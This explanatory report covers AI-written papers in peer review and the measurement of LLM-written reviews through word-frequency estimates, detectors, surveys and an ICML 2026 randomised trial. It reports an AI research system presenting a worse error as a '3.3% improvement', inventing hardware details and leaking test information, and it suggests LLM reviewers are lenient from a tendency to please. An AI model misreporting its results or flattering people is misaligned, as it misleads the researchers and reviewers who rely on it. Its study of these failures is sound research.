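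Intology says it submitted only one paper. If so, luck is a less likely explanation than it is for the workshop result, since random selection at ACL's acceptance rate would have accepted the paper only about a fifth of the time. But the company chose a paper it already thought was good and that had done well at a workshop. Neither experiment shows an AI system contributing to main-track research with a manuscript that nobody touched. Zochi's result is better evidence that AI systems can contribute to main-track research, while the AI Scientist's is better evidence of what a system can do without human changes to the manuscript.

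Another system, Autoscience's Carl, shows how much acceptance depends on the venue. Its papers went to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops. People wrote the related work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. According to Sakana AI, the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the papers were accepted anyway because the track is meant to be inclusive.

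The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 asked for papers with an AI system as the main author and had AI reviewers assess them first. The conference is useful for comparing AI systems and seeing where they fail, but it can't show how an AI-written paper would fare at an ordinary conference, where reviewers expect a human author and the paper would compete with human ones for a place.

### Papers whose authors don't say

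All of these teams were open about using AI, but other authors may not be. Readers suspected that one submission to ICLR 2026 was AI-generated. It ranked in the top 17% by score, and the conference accepted about 27% of valid submissions, so a paper with that rank would normally have had a good chance of acceptance.

If the suspicion was right, this score is more impressive than the one at the workshop, because it came from main-track reviewers who hadn't been asked to take part in an experiment. But text that looks machine-written doesn't prove that an AI did the research. A person may have had the idea and run the experiments, then left the writing to an LLM. A high score also doesn't mean the paper was accepted.

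Undisclosed AI-written papers are poor evidence about what AI systems can do. No one knows how many are submitted or rejected, and the ones that attract suspicion are probably the clumsier ones. They matter more for understanding how people might game peer review, because an author who wants a line on a CV would not take Sakana AI's precautions of asking permission, submitting only three papers and withdrawing the one that passed.

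### What the developers and their critics make of it

Sakana AI presents the workshop experiment as a Turing test for science, in which reviewers judge papers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. In a post about the *Nature* publication, Sakana AI says the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored ones. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it the first fully AI-authored paper to clear formal academic scrutiny. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, is a faculty member at the Canadian institute.

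The developers put at least as much weight on the trend across models as on the one paper that passed review. They had the AI Scientist write papers with older and newer LLMs and scored them with their own automated reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher, as did papers for which the system ran more experiments. The average paper from the newest models tested was close to borderline for a workshop. The correlation between score and release date is very unlikely to be chance, but there were only three to six papers per model, and the trend depends on how well an LLM's scores track quality.

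In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune expects much more progress and imagines communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another. The system currently works only in computer science, where it can run its experiments on a computer.

The developers also report that The AI Scientist once proposed a project very similar to one that a human team later published in the journal *Physica D*. The human team carried it out better. This suggests that the system can propose worthwhile projects, though it is one case among a very large number of ideas.

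Critics can point out that the venue was lenient and that people picked the submissions. They can also object that a workshop on negative results doesn't require the system to find a method that works, which is the hardest part of much machine-learning research. Sakana AI anticipated this objection and replied that science badly needs places to publish failures. That is true, but a failed experiment is informative only if it could have succeeded, and this one might have missed a real improvement because 57% of the test data was already in the training set.

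The developers' own list of failures gives critics more evidence. In one paper, the earlier version reported a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong graphics processors in that paper, because it had no information about its hardware and made up the details. In language-modelling experiments, the system sometimes got impressive scores because information about the upcoming text leaked into the model that was supposed to predict it. A careful reader can catch the false improvement, but the invented hardware and the leak are much harder to spot without the logs or the code. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the system's findings at face value and suggest treating its papers as hints for people to follow up.

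The critics are right that the workshop experiment shows that a polished manuscript with a serious hidden flaw could get past three workshop reviewers, as human authors' manuscripts have long done. The developers may still be right about the trend. The newest models in their tests date from mid-2025, so the failures and borderline scores are not a good guide to the systems of late 2026. The experiments are also too old and too small to test the ICLR chairs' claim that no current agent can write a typical paper alone.

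### A trial that could settle the matter

A better experiment would submit many papers to a main track, with no human selection. The developers would fix the system in advance, give it a list of topics and submit one paper per topic, however bad it looked and even if its code failed to test the hypothesis. The system would write its own replies to reviewers, and area chairs would decide whether to accept the papers before anyone withdrew them.

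A hundred papers would be enough for a useful answer. If the conference accepted ten, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate would be about 5% to 18%, below the 32% that ICLR's main track accepted in 2025. If it accepted none, the true rate would probably be under 4%. At four reviews each, the papers would need 400 reviews. That is about half a percent of what ICLR 2026 collected but still a lot of unpaid work, and the organisers would have to decide how much to tell the reviewers. A general notice to all reviewers, like the one at the workshop, would not reveal which papers were AI-written, but it might change how people review.

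Acceptance alone wouldn't show that the papers were sound. Experts with access to the code would need to check the AI-written papers, both accepted and rejected, along with a comparable set of human ones, without knowing which were which. If the accepted AI-written papers had many more serious errors than the accepted human ones, that would support the pessimists' view that a polished manuscript is no longer much evidence of the quality of the work behind it. Similar error rates would suggest that reviewers treat both kinds alike, whether or not they review them well.

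The trial would also have to record whether humans or LLMs wrote the reviews. A main-track acceptance would be weak evidence of human approval if the reviewers had pasted the paper into an LLM and submitted its output.

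## How many reviews are written by language models

Figures for LLM use in reviewing range from under 2% to more than half, sometimes for the same conference. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people count as use. A reviewer might ask ChatGPT to fix the grammar, have it turn five bullet points into a page, or upload the paper and paste the answer into the form. The reviewer hands over the whole judgement only in the last case.

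Researchers have tried four ways of measuring how many reviews language models write. They have compared the vocabulary of all the reviews at a conference before and after ChatGPT's release, run detectors on individual reviews, planted hidden phrases in papers, and asked reviewers whether they used a language model.

### Word counts across a whole conference

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, started from a sudden change in the adjectives reviewers used. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the first ICLR whose reviewers had ChatGPT, a sentence was almost 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and almost ten times as likely to contain "commendable". A single use of "meticulous" doesn't prove that an LLM wrote a particular review, but the change in frequency over thousands of reviews gives a fair idea of how much of the text came from an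 LLM.

The method treats all the sentences as a mixture. Let P be the pattern of words in human sentences, Q the pattern in LLM sentences, and α the share of sentences that come from an LLM. Then:

all sentences = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

If a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of LLM sentences and 4% of the sentences in a conference's reviews, then 4 = 2 × (1 − α) + 12 × α, where α is the share of review sentences produced by an LLM. This gives α = 0.2, or a fifth of the sentences, although the calculation doesn't identify which ones.

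A single word would give an unreliable estimate, so Liang and colleagues used all adjectives except technical terms. They estimated P from ICLR reviews of 2018 to 2022, and Q from reviews that an LLM wrote when given papers and the conference's review questions. They then chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences x. To check the method, they mixed human text with known proportions of LLM text, up to 25%. The estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. The best of the detectors they tried, which classify texts one at a time, was off by up to 11.2 points.

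For ICLR, the estimated share rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% after it. For NeurIPS it rose from 1.9% to 9.1%, and for the Conference on Robot Learning from 2.4% to 6.5%. The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the earlier figures roughly indicate the method's error. The highest estimate, 16.9%, was for EMNLP, a language processing conference which had no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for 15 journals in the *Nature* family showed no significant rise. These figures cover roughly the first year of ChatGPT and are now mainly useful as a starting point.

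These figures are shares of sentences, so 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten pasted in a complete LLM review or that every reviewer had an LLM write a tenth of the text. Liang and colleagues did not believe that many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write whole reviews. The estimate barely changed when they had ChatGPT proofread human reviews, but when they had it expand an outline into a full review, the method counted the result as LLM text. The figures therefore probably include text from many reviewers who decided on the content themselves and had ChatGPT write it up.

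The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to rebuttals. Tired reviewers looking for a shortcut could explain this pattern, but the same people might have written thin reviews without ChatGPT. The share was also higher in reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper, a milder form of what Tripepi saw in his two identical reviews.

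The method assumes that P and Q stay the same, so it becomes less reliable over time. In the example above, if people have picked up the word from reading LLM prose and now use it in 3% of their own sentences, the true LLM share is 11%, but the calculation still gives 20%. If reviewers have instead learned to delete the word, so that it remains in only 7% of LLM sentences, the true share is 40%.

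Estimates of LLM use in biomedical papers, rather than in peer reviews, depend heavily on the method. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues tracked 379 words across almost 1.2 million papers and extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict its frequency without LLMs. They estimated that 89% of open-access papers contained LLM-written or LLM-edited text by the end of 2025, according to *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года написаны* (2026). Earlier estimates for 2024 were only 12% to 16%, partly because the older word-count methods gave a lower bound. ERR Novaator's *Biomeditsiini teadusartiklitest valmib 90 protsenti tehisaru abiga* cautions that independent scientists have not yet assessed the new finding.

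In the same study, Kobak's team found LLM traces in 32% of short passages from methods sections but in 54% of complete methods sections, since a longer text has more places where an author might have used an LLM. For the same reason, the share of reviews containing some LLM text in 2023 was probably higher than Liang and colleagues' estimate, which was a share of sentences.

### A detector on every ICLR review

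In November 2025, Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews of his ICLR 2026 submissions that looked machine-written. They were long and full of bullet points, and they asked for analyses that reviewers in his field don't normally request. He offered a reward on social media to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews. Pangram Labs responded the next day, *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025).

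Pangram, whose detector the *Organization Science* editors used on their submissions, analyzed ICLR reviews with a newer model that sorts texts into five groups: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half had some AI involvement.

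As a control, the company ran the model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT's release. The model wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited. It labelled none as fully AI-generated. If it is as accurate on recent human writing, almost none of the 21% are purely human reviews that it mislabelled.

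However, the control doesn't cover edited reviews, which are harder to classify. None of the 2022 reviewers had polished a draft with ChatGPT, so the control doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes an edited review for a generated one. Pangram also sells the detector, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, so an independent test carries more weight than the company's own.

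ICLR ran two detectors on all of its 2026 reviews but did not publish the share marked as LLM-generated. It told area chairs about a review only if both detectors marked it as entirely LLM-generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of low quality among others. Requiring both detectors to agree protects innocent reviewers but misses more LLM-written reviews. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary on the episode, mentions reviews that looked clearly LLM-generated but that the detector Pangram had not flagged.

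### What detectors confuse

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews from conferences held in 2017 or earlier, which no LLM could have helped to write, and had several LLMs produce other reviews of the same papers. The LLMs wrote some from only the paper and the reviewing guidelines, wrote others by expanding the main points of a human review, and made others by polishing a human review for grammar and clarity. The researchers also included a set that they disguised to escape detection.

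Three of the detectors were open-source programs that measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The best of them caught about 70% of the fully generated reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts. The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8%. Pangram made no mistakes on purely human reviews, and GPTZero wrongly labelled 1% of them as AI.

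Pangram wrongly labelled 3.1% of LLM-polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, even though both products also have a "Mixed" label. The rate depended on which LLM polished the reviews. For Pangram, it was 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with a Qwen model.

The reviews that an LLM had expanded from human points matter more for interpreting the ICLR figure. On average, the LLM turned 163 words of human points into 679 words of review, and Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI". That label is reasonable as a description of the prose, because the LLM wrote most of it. But a reviewer who works this way may have read the paper and formed an opinion, so a conference can't tell from the label whether anyone used their own judgement. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes many such reviews and may overstate how many were fully AI-generated.

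Polishing alone is unlikely to explain the 21%. If people had written all 75,800 ICLR reviews and then carefully polished them with an LLM, Pangram would have labelled about 3.1% of them "AI", or 2,350 reviews, far fewer than the 15,899 it flagged. When a reviewer polishes carelessly, by also uploading the paper or forgetting to tell the LLM to leave the content alone, the LLM often adds points of its own. Pangram labels about 20% of such reviews "AI", so nearly every ICLR reviewer would have had to polish carelessly to produce 21%. LLMs probably composed most of the text in most of the flagged reviews, though it isn't known how many of those reviewers supplied the main points themselves.

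Reviewers can also disguise LLM text with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to sound less like a machine. In one part of the test, disguising fully generated reviews cut the share that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, although it labelled another 48.2% "Mixed". Some of the reviews in ICLR's edited groups might therefore be disguised LLM reviews, which would make the 21% too low. But when Saha and colleagues disguised human reviews that an LLM had only polished, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3% to 65.6%.

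### From a share to an accusation

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate the share of LLM-written reviews but not accurate enough to justify accusing individual reviewers. If people had written all of the roughly 76,000 reviews at a conference the size of ICLR 2026, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 8 false accusations. A rate of 1%, like GPTZero's on human reviews, would produce 760. Those 760 errors would raise the estimated share of LLM-written reviews by only one percentage point, but each would be a false accusation of misconduct.

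The reliability of a flag also depends on how common LLM-written reviews are. Suppose a detector catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human reviews. If LLMs wrote 20% of the 76,000 reviews, it would correctly flag about 14,900 and wrongly flag about 600, so about 4% of the flagged reviews would be human-written. If LLMs wrote only 1%, the same detector would correctly flag about 745 and wrongly flag about 750, so about half of the flagged reviews would be human-written.

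The risk is greatest where a conference allows reviewers to polish their reviews with a language model but bans any further use, as several do. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false positive rate at the scale of NeurIPS 2025, with over 75,000 reviews, could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That assumes every reviewer polished their reviews, so the real number would be lower, but probably still in the hundreds. They conclude that conferences can't currently enforce such a rule with detectors. A complete ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because flagging a polished review is then correct. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", so most of these smaller violations would go unnoticed.

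They also tried to build a better detector for peer review. One method compared a suspect review with 45 LLM-generated reviews of the same paper, but it wrongly flagged at least 4% of polished reviews. Another used a detector trained only on reviews, which worked well for LLMs included in its training data. When they left one model out of that data, however, the detector wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews polished with that model. Conferences can't know in advance which new model reviewers will use, so they can't rule out the same failure.

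### Three measures at one conference

ICML 2026 is the best conference for comparing the measures because Kim and colleagues published results from a detector, a survey and the hidden-phrase test for the same reviewing round. The results cover both of the conference's rules on LLMs, a complete ban and one that allowed limited use.

| Measure | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the hidden-phrase test flagged | about 1.5% of 53,000 | about 2.9% of 34,000 |
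| Surveyed reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% |

The hidden-phrase test gives the lowest figures because it flags a review only if the reviewer gave an LLM the conference's PDF and left two planted phrases in the answer. It misses reviewers who paste a draft into ChatGPT for polishing or put an LLM's critique in their own words. But the organisers estimated the chance of even one false flag among all 53,000 reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. Pangram claims an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per review, which would produce about five false flags in 53,000 human reviews.

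The reviewers who were allowed some LLM use show how much the test misses. Most of the 91.5% who reported using an LLM would not be expected to trigger the test, since they may only have polished their text or asked about the paper. But 16.2% of the surveyed reviewers under this rule reported having an LLM draft an outline or parts of a review, more than five times the 2.9% of reviews that the test flagged. The comparison is rough, because the first percentage is a share of reviewers and the second is a share of reviews. Still, the 1.5% under the ban is best read as a minimum.

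Of 732 surveyed reviewers who were banned from using LLMs, 165 (22.5%) admitted using one. The survey was anonymous, which should have made admissions easier, but the figure is probably still too low. Kim and colleagues excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, but these were only 1–2% of all reviewers, so including them would raise the figure by a few points at most. A bigger concern is that only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered. The respondents were also unusually conscientious: 41% said they had won the conference's top reviewing award, against 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%. No adjustment can correct for reviewers who broke the rule and chose not to answer the survey.

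Pangram's figures come from a stratified sample of 800 reviews, which Kim and colleagues weighted to represent the whole conference. For papers under the ban, Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written (95% confidence interval about 46% to 58%). The remaining 47.8% include both mixed and AI-generated texts, so the AI-generated share is smaller. For papers under the looser rule, Pangram classed 37.0% of reviews as human-written.

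The ban increased the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a rule, the share was 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. It also differed by reviewers' preferences, at 59.0% for those who had asked for the ban and 29.0% for those who had asked to be allowed to use LLMs.

Polishing explains part of the gap between the 22.5% who admitted using LLMs under the ban and the 47.8% of reviews that Pangram didn't class as fully human. Pangram classes some polished reviews as "Mixed" or "AI" even though a person supplied all the content. But polishing can't easily explain the whole gap, because Pangram classed about three-quarters of the carefully polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' test as human. Even if every reviewer under the ban had polished carefully, Pangram should have classed only about 25% of reviews as anything other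 than human-written.

Detector errors are also unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures. If the survey was right and Pangram correctly flagged every review by the 22.5% who admitted LLM use, it must also have wrongly flagged about a third of everyone else's reviews. Yet both the company's control and the independent test found error rates near zero on human text. Those tests used reviews from before ChatGPT, some of which may have been in Pangram's training data. Researchers can't easily repeat them on recent reviews, because they can't be sure which ones people wrote unaided. People who read LLM prose every day may also have started to write like it, but a rise in the error rate from near zero to a third would be enormous. More likely, many reviewers who broke the ban didn't answer the survey or didn't admit it.

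No comparable figures seem to exist yet for reviews at NeurIPS 2026 or ICLR 2027. Saha and colleagues note that NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use, but that figure covers only papers. Authors' complaints on social media aren't a reliable measure of how many reviews are AI-written.

### What reviewers asked the models to do

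The survey is more informative than the detectors about whether reviews still contain human judgement, because Kim and colleagues asked reviewers what they had used LLMs for. Of all reviewers who had used one, 73.8% had used it to edit or polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to look at related work. The ban forbade all three uses, but none of them requires the LLM to judge the paper.

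Among reviewers who were allowed limited use, 24.2% had an LLM brainstorm feedback or questions and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, although their rule prohibited both. The rule didn't mention some other common uses. In this group, 40.7% asked an LLM to check whether the paper was technically correct, which might well improve a review if the reviewer verifies the answer, and 22.8% had it expand notes into full text. Pangram would probably label most reviews written this way "AI", even where the reviewer had done all the thinking.

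Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known where the limits were. Some felt that the LLM had affected their opinion as well as their wording. One said it had influenced them to change their final judgement, and another no longer felt complete ownership of the review. Among LLM users, 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The survey probably attracted the more careful reviewers, so the share among all reviewers who use LLMs may be lower.

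Area chairs use LLMs about as often. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used one for their duties, for which ICML had given them no specific guidance. Of the 72 who described how they used it, 45.8% had combined the views of different reviewers and 5.6% had drafted parts of the meta-review. An area chair may therefore be deciding on a paper from an LLM's summary of reviews that LLMs also helped to write.

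## Whether machine-written reviews change scores and decisions

Comparing LLM-written reviews with human ones can't show whether LLMs change scores, because reviewers who use LLMs may differ from those who don't, and so may the papers they review. Random assignment avoids this problem. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to either the ban on LLMs or the rule that allowed limited use, then compared the scores and decisions.

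### The randomised experiment

A total of 16,877 main-track papers had authors who had agreed to review under the looser rule. The organisers randomly chose a tenth of these papers (1,686) to switch to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the looser rule.

| Outcome | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Papers accepted as spotlights | 2.6% | 2.1% |
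| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The clearest difference was that reviews were about 7% longer under the looser rule. Area chairs also rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but they may have been partly rewarding length. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference fell to 0.04. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators preferred reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information.

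The acceptance rates are close, but 1,686 papers are too few to rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2.7 percentage points fewer acceptances under the looser rule to about 1.7 points more. At ICML, a change of one percentage point in the acceptance rate is roughly 240 papers.

This comparison also has two weaknesses as a test of LLM use. First, papers under the looser rule could still go to reviewers working under the ban, and a rough count suggests that only about 60% of these papers' reviews came from people allowed to use an LLM. Kim and colleagues found that the results didn't change with the share of a paper's reviewers who were allowed to use one. Second, switching a paper to the ban also changed who reviewed it, since people who had asked to use LLMs could no longer be assigned to it. If those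 people are more lenient or more careful than other reviewers, the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the rule.

Randomising the reviewers avoids both weaknesses. About half of the reviewers had said they would accept either rule. Of those whose papers all allowed LLM use, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the looser rule. The two groups overlapped on 940 papers, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

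Reviewers under the looser rule scored the papers 0.002 points higher on the six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Their confidence differed by 0.004 points. They wrote 199 more characters, but this time area chairs did not rate their reviews higher. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because only 560 papers had the necessary ratings and the confidence interval, from −0.112 to 0.097, includes a difference of 0.08.

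Reviewers who used LLMs thought the LLMs had made more difference than this. In the survey after the conference, 76.2% of them said the LLM had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident. Either they overestimated the benefit, as people in other studies have, or the rules changed too few people's behaviour for the benefit to show up in the averages.

### A test of a rule, not of LLM use

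If everyone had obeyed, the experiment would have compared reviewers who used no LLM with reviewers who used one to understand the paper or polish their prose. Neither rule let reviewers delegate their judgement to an LLM. But many reviewers in both groups broke their rule, so the groups differed less than their instructions did, as in a drug trial where half of the people told to avoid the drug take it anyway.

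A rule that changes few people's behaviour can have almost no average effect even if LLMs strongly affect the scores of those who use them. To estimate the effect on a single review, divide the effect of the rule by the share of reviews in which it changed LLM involvement:

effect per review = effect of the rule ÷ gap in LLM involvement

Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in one randomised group and 35.4% in the other, a difference of 12.8 percentage points, so by that measure the rule changed about one review in eight. If an LLM raised the score by half a point in each of those reviews, the average would rise by only 0.064 points (0.5 × 0.128), which is inside the confidence interval.

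Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures allow it. The answer depends heavily on how one measures LLM involvement:

| Measure of LLM involvement | Gap between the rules | Possible effect on one review's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 12.8 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Reviewers who reported any LLM use | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |
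| Reviews that the hidden-phrase test flagged | 1.4 points | −4.8 to 5.1 |

Using Pangram's gap, LLM involvement could still raise or lower a score by about half a point, which is a lot when papers' average scores typically lie only about 0.7 points from the overall mean. The survey's gap is much wider, so using it, the effect could be only a tenth of a point. Using the hidden-phrase test, the effect could be as large as five points, which is the full range of the scale, so the experiment rules out almost nothing.

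These ranges differ because the measures pick up different behaviour. Reviewers in the survey mostly reported using models for polishing and explanation, which probably has little effect on a score. The hidden-phrase test comes closest to detecting delegated judgement, but it misses many cases, so the true gap for delegation may be larger than 1.4 points, by an unknown amount. The experiment is therefore good evidence that polishing and explanation are harmless, but weak evidence about the effect of delegation.

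The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The rule must affect scores only through LLM use. This would fail if, for example, banned reviewers had less time left for each paper and became harsher.
- Nobody can have used an LLM because of the ban who would otherwise have done without.
- The gap must be right for the randomised reviewers. The survey and the hidden-phrase test covered everyone, including people who had chosen their rule, so the survey's 69 points is probably too wide. Pangram's gap comes from 500 reviews in each group and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 points. At 7 points, the possible effect grows to a whole point.

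Even then, the result applies only to reviewers whose behaviour the rule changed. A reviewer who would have pasted in an LLM's review under either rule contributes nothing to the comparison. The experiment also left out the one-third of reviewers who had asked to use LLMs, who are probably the heaviest users.

An average difference of zero can also result from changes that cancel out. If LLMs raised the scores of weak papers and lowered those of strong ones, the conference might accept the same number of papers but worse ones. The spread of scores was similar under both rules, so the experiment gives no sign of a large change. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the papers independently, so equal acceptance rates don't show that reviewers chose equally well.

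### Why LLM-written reviews might score higher anyway

At ICLR 2026, reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Emi concludes from this that reviewers were using LLMs to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. He argues that if they had used an LLM only to express their own opinions, the average score should have been the same as in human reviews. He suspects that the models were lenient because they tend to please people.

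His argument assumes that reviewers who use LLMs would otherwise have scored papers like everyone else. Suppose that half of the reviewers are experts on their paper's subject and give it 4 on average, while the other half know less, find fewer faults and give it 5 on average. One expert in ten and half of the non-experts use an LLM, but only to write up what they already think. The LLM-written reviews will then average 4.8 and the others 4.4, even though the LLM hasn't changed any scores.

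This is confounding, in which a third factor, here expertise, affects both LLM use and the score. It is a realistic worry, because Liang and colleagues had already found more LLM text in reviews whose writers reported low confidence. Confounding could also hide a real tendency towards leniency, if hurried reviewers are both harsher and more likely to use an LLM.

It isn't certain either whether AI-generated reviews are more lenient or harsher than human ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier community analyses had found them harsher. It also describes a promising paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

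An older study by Russo Latona and colleagues (2024) more fairly compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews were AI-assisted, they gave higher scores, and having one was associated with a 3.1% increase in a paper's chance of acceptance. This difference matters most for borderline papers, where one generous review can change the decision.

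Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but the reviewers are still different people who chose whether to use an LLM. The 2024 result is compatible with the ICML experiment. An effect of about 3% on papers with an LLM-assisted review would shrink to well under one percentage point in a trial where the rule changed only a minority of reviews, which is too small for the ICML trial to detect. The 2024 study also covers an earlier generation of models, which is another reason not to apply its figure to 2026.

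### The choice of model matters more than the average

When a reviewer lets an LLM decide, the score depends heavily on which LLM it is. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models review the same 150 papers. When the papers declared no AI use, the average score was 8.43 from a model called Jev, 8.08 from Google's Flash and 7.73 from Google's Pro, but 4.29 from Anthropic's Sonnet and 3.95 from Anthropic's Haiku. Jev and Pro each rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or higher, compared with 96% for Flash, 17% for Sonnet and 7% for Haiku.

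For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions. A reviewer who follows Flash's verdicts will recommend accepting almost every paper, while one who follows Haiku's will recommend almost none. The average effect at ICML could therefore be near zero even if the choice of model helped some authors and hurt others. If half of the delegating reviewers used a generous model and half a strict one, their errors would largely cancel out across the conference, but not for a paper with one such review.

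A conference could correct for a model's general leniency by subtracting a constant from its scores, if it knew which model had written the review. Correcting a model that ranks papers in the wrong order would be harder. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, of which a third had been accepted as talks, a third accepted as posters and a third rejected. The models' scores broadly agreed with the conference's decisions, but each model had its own bias.

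*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* used only models trained before the submission period and switched off web search, to reduce the chance that the models already knew the outcomes. It then tested whether each model rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. This test is easy to pass, because a model can put many papers in the wrong order and still pass. The sample also had as many papers chosen for talks as rejected papers, whereas a real conference rejects most papers and chooses few for talks. Papers chosen for talks are easier to tell from rejected ones than borderline posters are.

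Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. For each possible score, they gave the model an example paper whose human reviewers had all agreed on that score, and told it to award the score only if the new paper was at least as good. The model still rated weaker papers higher than the human reviewers had, but its scores for stronger papers were closer to theirs.

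Any second reviewer would on average show some of this leniency towards low-scoring papers, because some of them scored low only by drawing unusually harsh reviewers. The same effect should make a second reviewer harsher on the top papers, some of which drew unusually kind reviewers. GPT-5-mini wasn't noticeably harsher on those, which suggests that it was generous overall. Leniency towards weak papers is the more worrying error for anyone who treats acceptance as evidence of soundness, because it lets in papers that should have been rejected.

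The ratings also changed a great deal with the reviewer's instructions to the model. So a reviewer who already dislikes a paper and asks for a critical review may get a low score that only repeats the reviewer's opinion. Some ICML survey respondents had seen reviewers decide on a recommendation and then use an LLM to justify it.

GPT-5-mini also wrote more than the human reviewers about empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less about novelty and clear presentation. A finance study, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), had GPT-4o referee conference papers, then repeated the exercise with GPT-5 to see whether a newer model could judge what the older one could not. It similarly concludes that an LLM can judge a finance paper's correctness and clarity but not its importance. ICLR's chairs also divide a paper's merit into correctness and significance. If the finding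 holds in machine learning, LLMs would be more useful for checking papers than for choosing among them.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers' scores could rise significantly after an LLM rewrote a paper. This weakness also affects the correctness of the reviews, because better writing may deserve some credit but rewriting doesn't add experiments or fix proofs.

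### Steady scores can still be wrong

Models don't always give the same paper the same score twice. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each, producing almost 14,000 reviews in all. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

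GPT-6-Sol gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. Voss treats the inconsistency as a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer, but ten identical scores is a strict test. To match all ten scores 56.5% of the time, GPT-6-Sol would need about a 94% chance of giving a paper its usual score in each run, assuming that chance is constant.

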